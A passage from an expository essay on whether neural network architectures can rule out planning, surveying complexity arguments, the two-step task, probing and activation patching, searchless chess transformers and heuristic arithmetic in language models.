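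Once the leaves can take values from 0 to 9, excluding planning by using a single neuron means getting some trees wrong. Consider four trees in which a different one of the four left leaves is 8 and the other three are 0, while the right leaves are always 4, 0, 0, 0. The neuron should turn left on all four. Since it only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, it must then also turn left on their average, where every left leaf is 2 and the best right leaf is still 4, so the correct turn is right. No choice of weights gets all five trees right, and a network with more layers that does so could again compute intermediate quantities.

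### The clock and the pizza

A network's architecture determines which functions it can compute, but has less influence over which algorithm training finds to compute them. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where counting returns to 0 after 58. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

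On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. One way to compute this is to add the angles. The 10 is at 300 degrees and the 3 is at 90, and their sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only needs to identify that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. This fails for numbers directly across from each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the center.

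The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ a different score. With $w = 2\pi k/59$, where the whole number $k$ sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score doesn't depend on $c$, so it never changes which answer scores highest. It only makes the scores weak and sensitive to noise when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. A Pizza network left with only one of its circles got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

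The Clock algorithm has to multiply numbers derived from the two inputs, while the Pizza algorithm only needs absolute values. A transformer's *attention* mechanism, which decides from the input how much each position contributes, can supply the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied how much attention the network had. They replaced its attention matrix $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

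where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the transformer is a standard one, and at $\alpha = 0$ its attention ignores the input. By the team's measures, networks with a low $\alpha$ mostly learned Pizza and networks with a high $\alpha$ mostly learned Clock, though both got every test sum right. Wider networks needed more attention before Clock took over, presumably because their linear layers could do more. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and about two thirds of the successful one-layer networks didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all.

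The balance between attention and linear layers affected how the network added, but not whether it could. The experiment also didn't prove that Clock is impossible without attention, since ordinary layers can approximate multiplication if they are wide enough. Similarly, removing a component that search seems to need may make search a less common result of training, even though networks in the class can still implement it.

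Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there were two algorithms. They examined what reached the neurons after the attention step in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both, over 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of Pizza. After training hundreds more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the two architectures run the same algorithm and that Clock doesn't arise in practice.

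They did find a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. But they count it as part of the same family, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. Zhong's measures, however, had clearly separated the two published networks. On a scale where 1 means the output is equally sensitive to both inputs, the Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33.

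The two teams studied the same weights for a task that a child can do, and they disagree about whether the networks run one algorithm or two. Researchers could easily disagree in the same way about whether a network runs a search or a long series of heuristics. To exclude planning as an algorithm, an engineer has to specify which intermediate quantities the network must not compute and how complicated a mapping researchers may use to look for them.

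### Excluding growth

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, without having to identify which algorithm a network runs. For planning, the size could be the number of steps to look ahead or the number of junctions on a map. A claim of this kind has the form: for every resource limit $b$ there is a size $N$ such that, for every $n > N$, no network within the limit $b$ chooses correctly on all problems of size $n$.

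A network of two-input gates is an easy example. With $L$ layers, its output depends on at most $2^L$ leaves, because each layer at most doubles the number. In a tree of depth $d$ with leaf values from 0 to 9, any of the $2^d$ leaves can decide the correct first turn, so the network needs at least $d$ layers. A network with five layers can use at most 32 leaves, so it cannot always be right on trees of depth 6, which have 64.

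This proof covers every possible wiring without requiring a definition of planning. It doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a single neuron can take input from any number of leaves, so theorems about these networks need harder methods. Those theorems usually limit only the depth and let the number of neurons grow with the problem. If the total size were fixed as well, the claim would be trivially true, because a network with 1,000 inputs can't take in a problem that needs 2,000 numbers to describe.

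The theorem is general, but it doesn't rule out planning on small problems. A five-layer circuit can still plan perfectly on trees up to depth 5, so a proof about depth 6 offers no protection against a harmful plan that takes four steps. Some theorems establish only that a suitable $N$ exists, without giving its value, so they don't show that the networks fail on any particular problem.

Such a theorem also doesn't rule out networks that are right most of the time, like the policy that read only the rightmost leaf. And because it limits what networks can compute by any method, it isn't specific to planning. A five-layer circuit in a tree of depth 6 may still plan by looking several steps ahead, then act on an incomplete answer that is sometimes wrong.

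Block faced the same difficulty. One objection to his lookup machine was that an intelligent system must avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. He replied that "avert" is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, a lookup machine with some clever savings might do so. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not count as intelligent, since human thinking may also work only on problems of limited length. Excluding growth is a claim about problems of unlimited length, but an engineer deploys one network on problems of limited length. The guarantee is useful only if the network reaches its limit on problems smaller than the ones that matter.

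### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem seems to rule out all such guarantees. It concerns *semantic* properties of programs, meaning those that depend only on what a program computes. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given semantic property, unless all programs have it or none do.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program behaves like a certain route planner. For any program $a$ and input $i$, we could write a new program that first runs $a$ on $i$ and then does whatever the route planner does. The new program behaves like the route planner if $a$ stops, and never produces a route if $a$ runs forever. The checker would therefore reveal whether $a$ stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

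The theorem doesn't apply directly to one fixed, finite network. A forward pass always stops, and a network with 64 on-off inputs has only $2^{64}$ possible inputs, so a tester could in principle try them all. At a billion inputs per second this would take about 585 years, so the obstacle for finite networks is computing time. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* is part of an effort to find similar results for Boolean circuits, which are finite, about how hard it is to determine properties of the functions they compute. Even checking whether a circuit ever outputs a 1 has no known method that is fast on every circuit.

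Rice's theorem also applies only to semantic properties, which are properties of the function a program computes. Excluding an algorithm is a claim about how the program computes that function. Block's table and a tree search can compute the same function, so "chooses its action by planning" isn't a semantic property, and the theorem doesn't settle whether anyone could detect planning. Some facts about how a program works are easy to check, such as whether its text contains a loop.

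Finally, the theorem is about a checker that must handle any program, whereas an engineer who chooses an architecture limits which programs are possible. Some programming languages prevent certain errors in this way, by accepting only programs written in a form that makes those errors impossible. An architecture that excluded planning would work on the same principle.

### What a claim of exclusion has to specify

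The claim "This architecture can't plan" is therefore incomplete. A complete claim specifies whether it excludes a behavior, an algorithm or growth, what kind of planning it covers, and the problem size at which the exclusion begins. The kind of planning matters because a network that can't run a search that works for any goal may still look two moves ahead towards a fixed one. "No five-layer circuit of two-input gates always finds the best first turn in a tree of depth 6" is a complete claim. It excludes growth, covers lookahead by any method, and applies from depth 6.

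## What tests can tell internal planning from heuristics?

Whether a particular trained network plans is an empirical question, and good performance doesn't settle it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of image models that recognize an elephant by the texture of its hide and a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it.

Experimenters can change the task and watch the policy's actions, or they can read and alter the network's activations. Either kind of test can tell a planner from a bag of heuristics only if the two should respond differently.

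### Changing the goal, the route, the size or the time

Psychologists have long tested animals for planning by changing the goal. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavor. The experimenter then makes one flavor unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and lets the animal press again without delivering any pellets. An animal that chooses by predicting the outcome should avoid the lever for the unattractive flavor, while one that presses out of habit should treat both levers alike, because both were rewarded in training. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports that animals respond to the change early in training but can stop doing so after long practice.

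In a devaluation test, the experimenter withholds the food pellets so that the animal can't learn the levers' new values by trying them. The equivalent for a network is to freeze the weights and choose a goal that was left out of training. Otherwise the network may pass by using a separate set of rules learned for each goal. The test can also miss a planner, because a network that learned to look ahead towards a goal fixed in its weights won't respond to a new one.

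Blocking a route tests whether a policy has a transition model. In the courier example, only the courier with a map took another route as soon as she heard that the bridge was closed. But a policy without a transition model can also pass if its training included that closure and taught it a rule such as "if the bridge is closed, turn right". A planner will fail the test if its input doesn't show the closure.

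Testing a policy on larger problems can mislead. Larger problems should favor a general method over rules tied to familiar patterns, but in the tree example, the rule that reads only the rightmost leaf fails less often on the larger tree, while the seven-gate circuit, which does look ahead, has no inputs for the extra leaves. Similarly, the small transformer that learned to search graphs failed at distances slightly longer than those in its training, which is poor evidence about what it does at shorter ones.

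More computing time should help a planner more than a policy of stored responses, and it did help the Sokoban network that stood still for six steps. But a recurrent version of the voting policy that reads one leaf per step and keeps a running total would also improve until it had read all eight leaves, even though it never looks ahead. The circuit would gain nothing from more time because it has its answer after three layers.

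### The two-step task

Research on human and animal learning gives reason for caution about all such tests. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task*, which is meant to detect planning from choices alone. Akam and colleagues simulated a simplified version in which an agent chooses action A or B on each trial. Action A leads to state *a* 80% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

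The informative trials are those on which the agent chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A *model-free* learner, which adjusts the value of an action directly by the reward that follows it, becomes more likely to choose A again. A *model-based* learner uses a transition model to compute

$$Q(A) = P(a\mid A)\,V(a) + P(b\mid A)\,V(b),$$

where $V$ is its current estimate of each state's value. Suppose all values start at 0.5 and each learner moves its estimate halfway towards the latest outcome. After the reward in *b*, the model-free learner has $Q(A) = 0.75$ and $Q(B) = 0.5$, so it favors A. The model-based learner raises $V(b)$ to 0.75, which gives $Q(A) = 0.55$ and $Q(B) = 0.70$. It favors B, because B usually leads to *b*.

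The original task has rare transitions on 30% of trials, a further choice in each second state, and reward probabilities that drift between 0.25 and 0.75. Planning gives little or no advantage under those conditions. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning did not improve accuracy on the original task. In the simplified version, the planner does better, with rewards on 64.9% of trials against 59.4% for the model-free learner. That difference would give an animal a reason to plan or to find substitutes for planning.

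### Habits that look like plans

In the simplified task, even the ordinary model-free learner seemed to take transitions into account, although Akam and colleagues had built it to ignore them. When the learner has a strong preference, it has usually picked the better action, which produces more rewarded trials after common transitions and more unrewarded trials after rare ones. These two kinds of trial therefore tend to occur when the learner already has a strong preference, and that preference leads it to repeat its choice. The false sign of planning disappeared when the researchers added a term to their analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

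That correction doesn't help with an agent that uses the last outcome as a cue. Akam and colleagues expanded a model-free learner's input to include the last state it had reached and whether it got a reward there. It learned four fixed rules: choose A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and choose B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. The table shows what each agent tends to do after choosing A.

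| What happened after A | Model-free learner | Planner | Four fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats A | Repeats A | Chooses A |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats A | Switches to B | Chooses B |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches to B | Switches to B | Chooses B |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches to B | Repeats A | Chooses A |

The last two columns match, but the four rules use only the previous trial, while the planner's value estimates also reflect earlier trials. An analysis of several past trials can therefore distinguish the planner from the rules.

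The *latent-state* agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It estimates which state is currently the good one and has a fixed action for each, choosing A if it is *a* and B if it is *b*. With reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a reward in *b* multiplies the odds in favor of *b* by 4, and a missing reward in *b* divides them by 4. Two rewards in *b* turn even odds into 16 to 1, apart from a small correction for the chance that the states have just swapped. The agent uses many past trials, so its choices look very much like the planner's, and it gets about as many rewards. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting models to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but they expect this to be harder with real subjects, who provide less data and may mix strategies.

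They doubt that fixed rules explain most of the human results, because these rules take long experience to learn and people usually do only about 200 trials, after the experimenters have explained the task. A network can practice for millions of trials, so it could learn the rules.

One remedy is to change the transitions too, so that A sometimes leads mostly to *b*. A reward in *b* then no longer always favors the same choice. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task with such reversals. The reversals make the substitute harder to learn, but an agent could still track four hidden situations instead of two and store a response for each.

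Tests can also mistake planning for a model-free heuristic. Akam and colleagues mention proposals that seemingly model-free choices come from planning over whole sequences of actions. If a reward raises the value of the sequence "A, then left", the agent repeats A, whichever transition followed it.

### A recurrent network takes the test

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on the two-step task. At each step the network received its last action and reward along with the current observation. The team then froze the weights, so any further adaptation had to come from changes in the network's internal state. In all eight training runs, the network made the choices expected of a model-based learner. Its choices depended on earlier trials as well as the latest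 one, which counts against the four fixed rules. The team also compared the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward, with those of the two standard learners. The model-based learner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, while the model-free learner's accounted for practically none.

So model-free training can produce behavior that looks like planning, but that behavior doesn't establish whether the network planned. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on the same approach, reported similar behavior. It cited the analysis by Akam and colleagues and suggested that its network was probably model-free, with a suitable representation of the state.

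Later work with newly trained networks supports that suspicion. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) found that model-based and latent-state models both fitted their networks' choices well overall, but only the latent-state model gave choice probabilities consistent with the networks' on individual trials. Further training brought the networks closer to that model. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) plotted how much each outcome shifted a network's preference against how strong that preference already was. With small deviations, the network resembled an agent that infers the hidden state. Such an agent changes its preference little when it is already confident, whereas a model-based learner reacts strongly to surprises.

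These results count against the particular planners that the researchers fitted. They can't exclude a planner that makes the same inference about the hidden state. If such a planner gives probability $p$ to *a* being the good state, then

$$Q(A) - Q(B) = 0.36\,(2p-1)$$

in the simplified task, which is positive exactly when $p > \tfrac12$. It therefore prefers the same action as the latent-state agent on every trial, although it computes where each action leads and the latent-state agent doesn't. Behavior in this task can't separate them. The same difficulty applies to *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), which concluded from the choices of an early large language model that it used a deliberate, model-based approach.

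### Reading future moves with a probe

When two mechanisms produce the same choices, researchers have to look inside. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network, while choosing its first turn in the tree, already represents its second. She can proceed as follows:

1. She runs the network on thousands of trees and records the activations $h$ of one layer just before the first turn.
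2. She lets the agent walk on and notes which way it goes at the second fork.
3. On part of these data, she fits a probe such as $p(\text{left}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. She adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the network alone.
4. She measures how often the probe is right on trees that she kept aside.

An accuracy of 85% means little without baselines. If the agent goes left at 80% of second forks, a probe that always answers "left" scores 80%. The first turn may also predict the second, if the agent tends to turn the same way twice. The researcher therefore trains the same kind of probe on the raw input, on the first turn alone, and on the activations of an untrained network with random weights. The raw input contains all the leaf values, so a flexible probe might compute the second turn from them. Only accuracy beyond these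 baselines suggests that training made the information easier to read. She can also give each tree an arbitrary label. If the probe fits those labels equally well, it can memorize answers.

A probe can read information that doesn't affect the action. For example, a network might choose its first turn by adding up votes, then use that choice in a separate group of neurons to predict the second turn. A probe on those neurons would beat every baseline, but removing the neurons wouldn't change the first turn. Sharkey and colleagues list it among the field's open problems that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

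Probes can also miss planning that is present. A linear probe can't decode a quantity that the network stores in a nonlinear form, and a probe for future moves may find nothing in a network that plans in terms of threats.

### Altering the plan

*Activation patching* tests whether the output depends on particular activations, using the same kind of swap as the tests for causal abstraction. It takes three runs:

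1. The researcher runs the network on a tree where it turns left, and records its preference for left as a score $y_1$.
2. She runs it on a tree where it turns right, records the score $y_2$, and saves the activations of the neurons that seem to hold the plan.
3. She runs it on the original tree again, overwrites those neurons with the saved activations, and lets the later layers compute as usual. This gives a score $y_{\text{patched}}$.

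The size of the effect is

$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_1}{y_2 - y_1}.$$

The patch's effect is 0 if the score doesn't change and 1 if the score becomes the same as on the other tree. For example, if the score is 2 on the original tree, −2 on the other tree and −1 after the patch, the effect is 0.75. For comparison, the researcher patches other neurons, and also patches in activations from trees where the network makes the same plan.

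If overwriting neurons' activity has a large effect on an agent's behavior, the neurons matter, but they don't necessarily represent a plan, because overwriting a tally of heuristics' votes for the next move could also turn the agent around. The researcher needs to test a prediction that would hold only if the neurons represented a plan. For example, in a recurrent agent that carries a plan from move to move, a researcher could replace "left, then right" with "right, then left". If the neurons hold a plan, both turns should tend to follow the new route, whereas changing the votes for the first turn should affect only that turn. Researchers have used probes and interventions of this sort on chess networks, language models and Sokoban agents, and report signs of lookahead in some of them.

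Patching can also mislead. The overwritten activations may form a combination that never occurs naturally and activate a normally dormant pathway, so that the result misrepresents how the network usually works. Finding no effect is ambiguous too, because the network may hold a second copy of the plan elsewhere.

### One network, many explanations

Even successful interventions may not identify a single algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is the alarm problem that no single neuron can solve. The network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could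 check for "only the first" and "only the second" separately and combine the results.

The team first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit, and most are incompatible with one another.

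They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate quantities. They tested each placement by swapping activations. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. The proof by Sutter and colleagues relies on arbitrarily complicated mappings, but here simple assignments of neurons to logic gates were enough.

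As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though with no significant further drop beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These are toy networks, and they accept that the problem of multiple interpretations might not carry over to large language models. They think anyone who believes it disappears at scale should show why.

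One response is to require an explanation to meet several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues discuss such a proposal, borrowed from cognitive neuroscience, to explain a network at several levels and try to refute each explanation with separate tests. An account of planning might have to predict responses to new goals and blocked routes, beat the baselines for probes, and predict the effect of each patch. This would eliminate many candidates, but Méloux and colleagues don't show that it would leave only one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out in their experiments.

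Researchers may not need a unique explanation of how a network works to show that it plans. They can conclude that it does if, in every explanation that survives the tests, the network computes future states and uses them to choose its action. If it looks ahead in some surviving explanations but only adds up votes from heuristics in others, the tests have not settled whether it plans.

### Why a failed search doesn't show absence

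A bag of heuristics becomes a less plausible explanation as positive results accumulate, for example if a network reroutes around closures that were absent from training, and changing its representation of a future move also changes its present move as predicted. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because each test covers only particular quantities in particular parts of the network on particular inputs. The network may represent its plans in another form, or plan only when its heuristics give no clear answer.

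Even a test that detects planning whenever it occurs can miss a network that plans only on some inputs. If a network plans on a fraction $p$ of trees, the chance that $n$ random trees include none of those cases is $(1-p)^n$. A network that plans on one tree in a thousand would show no planning in a test of 3,000 trees about 5% of the time. If the rare trees are more common after deployment, the test is weak evidence of how often the network will plan then.

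Positive and negative results differ even more in what they can show when the claim is about an architecture. Finding one trained network that plans is enough to refute the claim that its architecture rules out planning, but finding one that doesn't plan isn't enough to prove that claim.

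## How far can a network get without searching at run time?

The strongest chess programs search a tree of possible continuations before every move. A network that plays without such a search chooses moves using only what its layers can compute from the current position, so its strength indicates how much good play depends on programmed search.

### A chess player taught by Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish 16 rate every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds searching on each move. It measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the team converted $c$ centipawns into a chance of winning:

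$$\text{win percentage} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

A player who is one pawn ahead has about a 59% chance of winning. The dataset contains 15.3 billion rated moves from about 530 million positions, which would take a single copy of Stockfish 24 years to produce.

The team then trained transformers to predict these ratings. The largest has 270 million weights in 16 layers. It receives a position and one legal move, and gives a probability $p_i$ to each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%. If $z_i$ is the win percentage that interval $i$ represents, the predicted value of move $a$ in position $s$ is

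$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} p_i(s,a)\,z_i.$$

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest $\hat{Q}$. It never generates the opponent's reply or a second move of its own.

The team also trained networks to rate positions instead of moves. To choose a move with one of these, the program has to try each legal move and rate the resulting position, so it uses the rules of chess as a transition model for one step. A third type of network predicts the move Stockfish would choose, without comparing values. In tests with small networks, the move raters solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, the position raters 77.5% and the move predictors 65.7%. Much of the difference came from the amount of training data, because each position supplies only one chosen move but about 30 rated moves.

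### How well it plays

Chess players measure strength in Elo. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among programs and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, in which a program had to find the whole winning sequence, one move at a time.

| Program | Tree search at run time | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
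| 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. Adding search to its network gained it 440 points over the value network alone.

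The transformer can't have memorized the puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. But it is clearly weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. With an Elo rating 412 points lower, it should score about 9% against Stockfish, and it fails 23 times as many puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

Against humans in fast games on Lichess, the same network reached a rating of 2895, which the paper calls grandmaster level. That rating may overstate its strength, because the network was bad at finishing won games and people, unlike programs, often resign lost ones. The team had labelled every forced win as 100%, so a mate in three got the same value as a mate in five, and the network could switch between winning plans without completing one. To fix this, when the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish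 agreed, the program let Stockfish choose among them, so search helped to finish some games that were already won.

The result shows that strong play needs no programmed tree search at run time. The experiments measured only the network's play, so they don't rule out lookahead inside it. Its sixteen layers could carry out several steps of calculation, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer might spread the steps of a search over its layers. They compared small networks with the same number of weights but different depths. The 2-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles and the 4-layer network 40.5%. Those with 8 and 16 layers solved about 80%, and 32 layers brought no further gain. Lookahead over several layers would benefit from depth, but so would heuristics that build on the results of other heuristics.

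### Searchless chess in 2026

The strongest searchless player reported since then uses a network from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). This transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts its attention to the geometry of the position. The team trained it on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search, so it too learned from the results of search. When the program rates the outcome of every legal move and picks the best, it reaches 2466 Elo, on a scale that fixes the 270-million-weight transformer at 2299, and solves 97.2% of the puzzles.

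The network can also output a move directly, using one forward pass per move. It still reaches 2374 Elo this way and solves 93.5% of puzzles, so even the one-step comparison of values isn't necessary for play at this level. That comparison adds 92 Elo points but takes about 20 times the computation. These results don't show whether the single pass contains lookahead, though Monroe and colleagues mention evidence of learned planning in an earlier Leela network.

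Further training has added little playing strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, let a Chessformer network play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning. Their best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo points, and they warn that picking the best of many runs inflates such a figure. Puzzle scores are a poor measure of how well a network plays whole games. Training the network on puzzles alone raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points.

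Their tests also show that a network without search has most trouble with long checkmate puzzles. The original network solves 99.9% of puzzles that require checkmate in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, and their first moves also seem harder to find. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, of which the network solves 77.2%, then it finds that first move only about 75% of the time. Either a limited internal search or pattern rules that become less reliable for long combinations would produce this decline.

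Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks because the label rests on ratings from fast online games or from tournaments among programs, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the word for one of these networks and reports five wins in five games against one player rated above 2100. *CHSM8* (2026), a later paper on searchless chess, acknowledges that such transformers still make tactical errors that an engine using search would avoid.

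### Subtraction with a bag of heuristics

Many narrow rules might be enough for a network to do this well without any search, internal or external. Researchers have traced such rules in networks that do simpler tasks. Those tasks involve no planning, but the findings show how a network can implement a bag of heuristics.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Its main example is Llama3-8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for each operation.

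Many of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern. One in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The team sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of this sort. Roughly, the score of a possible answer $r$ to problem $x$ is a sum over neurons,

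$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_n a_n(x)\,b_n(r),$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ on the problem and $b_n(r)$ is how much that neuron favors $r$. No single neuron determines that the answer is 158. Each raises its score slightly, along with the scores of other numbers, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

To test this account, the team switched off all neurons of one type and gave the model problems that fit that type's pattern. Accuracy on these problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on problems that didn't fit. The model still often answered correctly because other rules supported the right answer. The team then chose which neurons to remove for each problem, based on the rules that applied to it. Removing 25 per layer left Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, with almost no correct answers. Removing the same number of heuristic neurons at random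 reduced accuracy far less.

Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but these rules gave less total support to the correct answer. They acknowledge that they defined the types of rule by what humans can recognize, and that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Why a few rules cover many cases

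A simplified example shows how such rules can handle problems that training never included. Suppose a network has three kinds of rule for subtraction:

- 34 rules detect which band of 30 numbers the result falls in, such as 150 to 179.
- Ten rules detect its last digit.
- Three rules detect its remainder after division by 3.

For 226 − 68, the first kind of rule favors the numbers from 150 to 179. The last digits, 6 and 8, imply a result that ends in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. Divided by 3, 226 and 68 leave remainders of 1 and 2, so the result must leave a remainder of 2, and only 158 does. Together, the 47 rules can identify the answer to any of about half a million subtractions among the numbers below 1,000. The last-digit rule doesn't depend on the other digits, so it works just as well on pairs of numbers that never appeared together in training.

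The bands are the weak point because the network has to estimate the size of the result. For 226 − 77, the answer is 149, just below the edge of a band. If the network's estimate is slightly too high, it picks the next band, and the other rules then lead it to 179. Most estimates aren't near an edge, so a test on random problems would show a high score with occasional errors of exactly 30.

### Othello and the order of events

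In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, then flips the trapped discs. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, was trained only on lists of random legal moves and learned to predict which moves are legal next. Linear probes can recover the state of the board from its activations.

The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports how OthelloGPT seems to work out the state of the board. One rule applies when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the estimate. Some neurons recognize arrangements that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the layers identify about 75% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Other neurons mainly track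 how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner moves are never legal at the start of a game.

Removing the neurons for an arrangement in layers 3 to 6 lowers the probability of the matching move by only 1.5 points on average. Removing them in the last layer raises it by 15 points, so the neurons there suppress the move. The whole collection is very accurate. Only about one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions is an illegal move, though a short program that followed the rules would make no errors.

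The researchers consider a bag of heuristics the best explanation but "cannot rule out" that the network also learned a compact algorithm. A reader of the post objected that the two can be hard to distinguish. As with the recursive tree search and the layered circuit, a network could make at once all the checks that a program would make in a loop, and the checks would then look like unrelated rules.

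Another reader pointed out that the obvious way to reconstruct the board is to replay the game, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. On this view, training led to heuristics because the network lacked depth. If so, the limit prevented the network from replaying the game but barely reduced its accuracy.

### When the cues disagree

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" For two quantities with numbers $r_1, r_2$ and units of size $s_1, s_2$, the correct answer depends on the sign of

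$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2).$$

Here $M \approx -0.04$, so 1.2 m is only slightly larger. The models were accurate when $M$ was far from zero and much less accurate when it was near zero.

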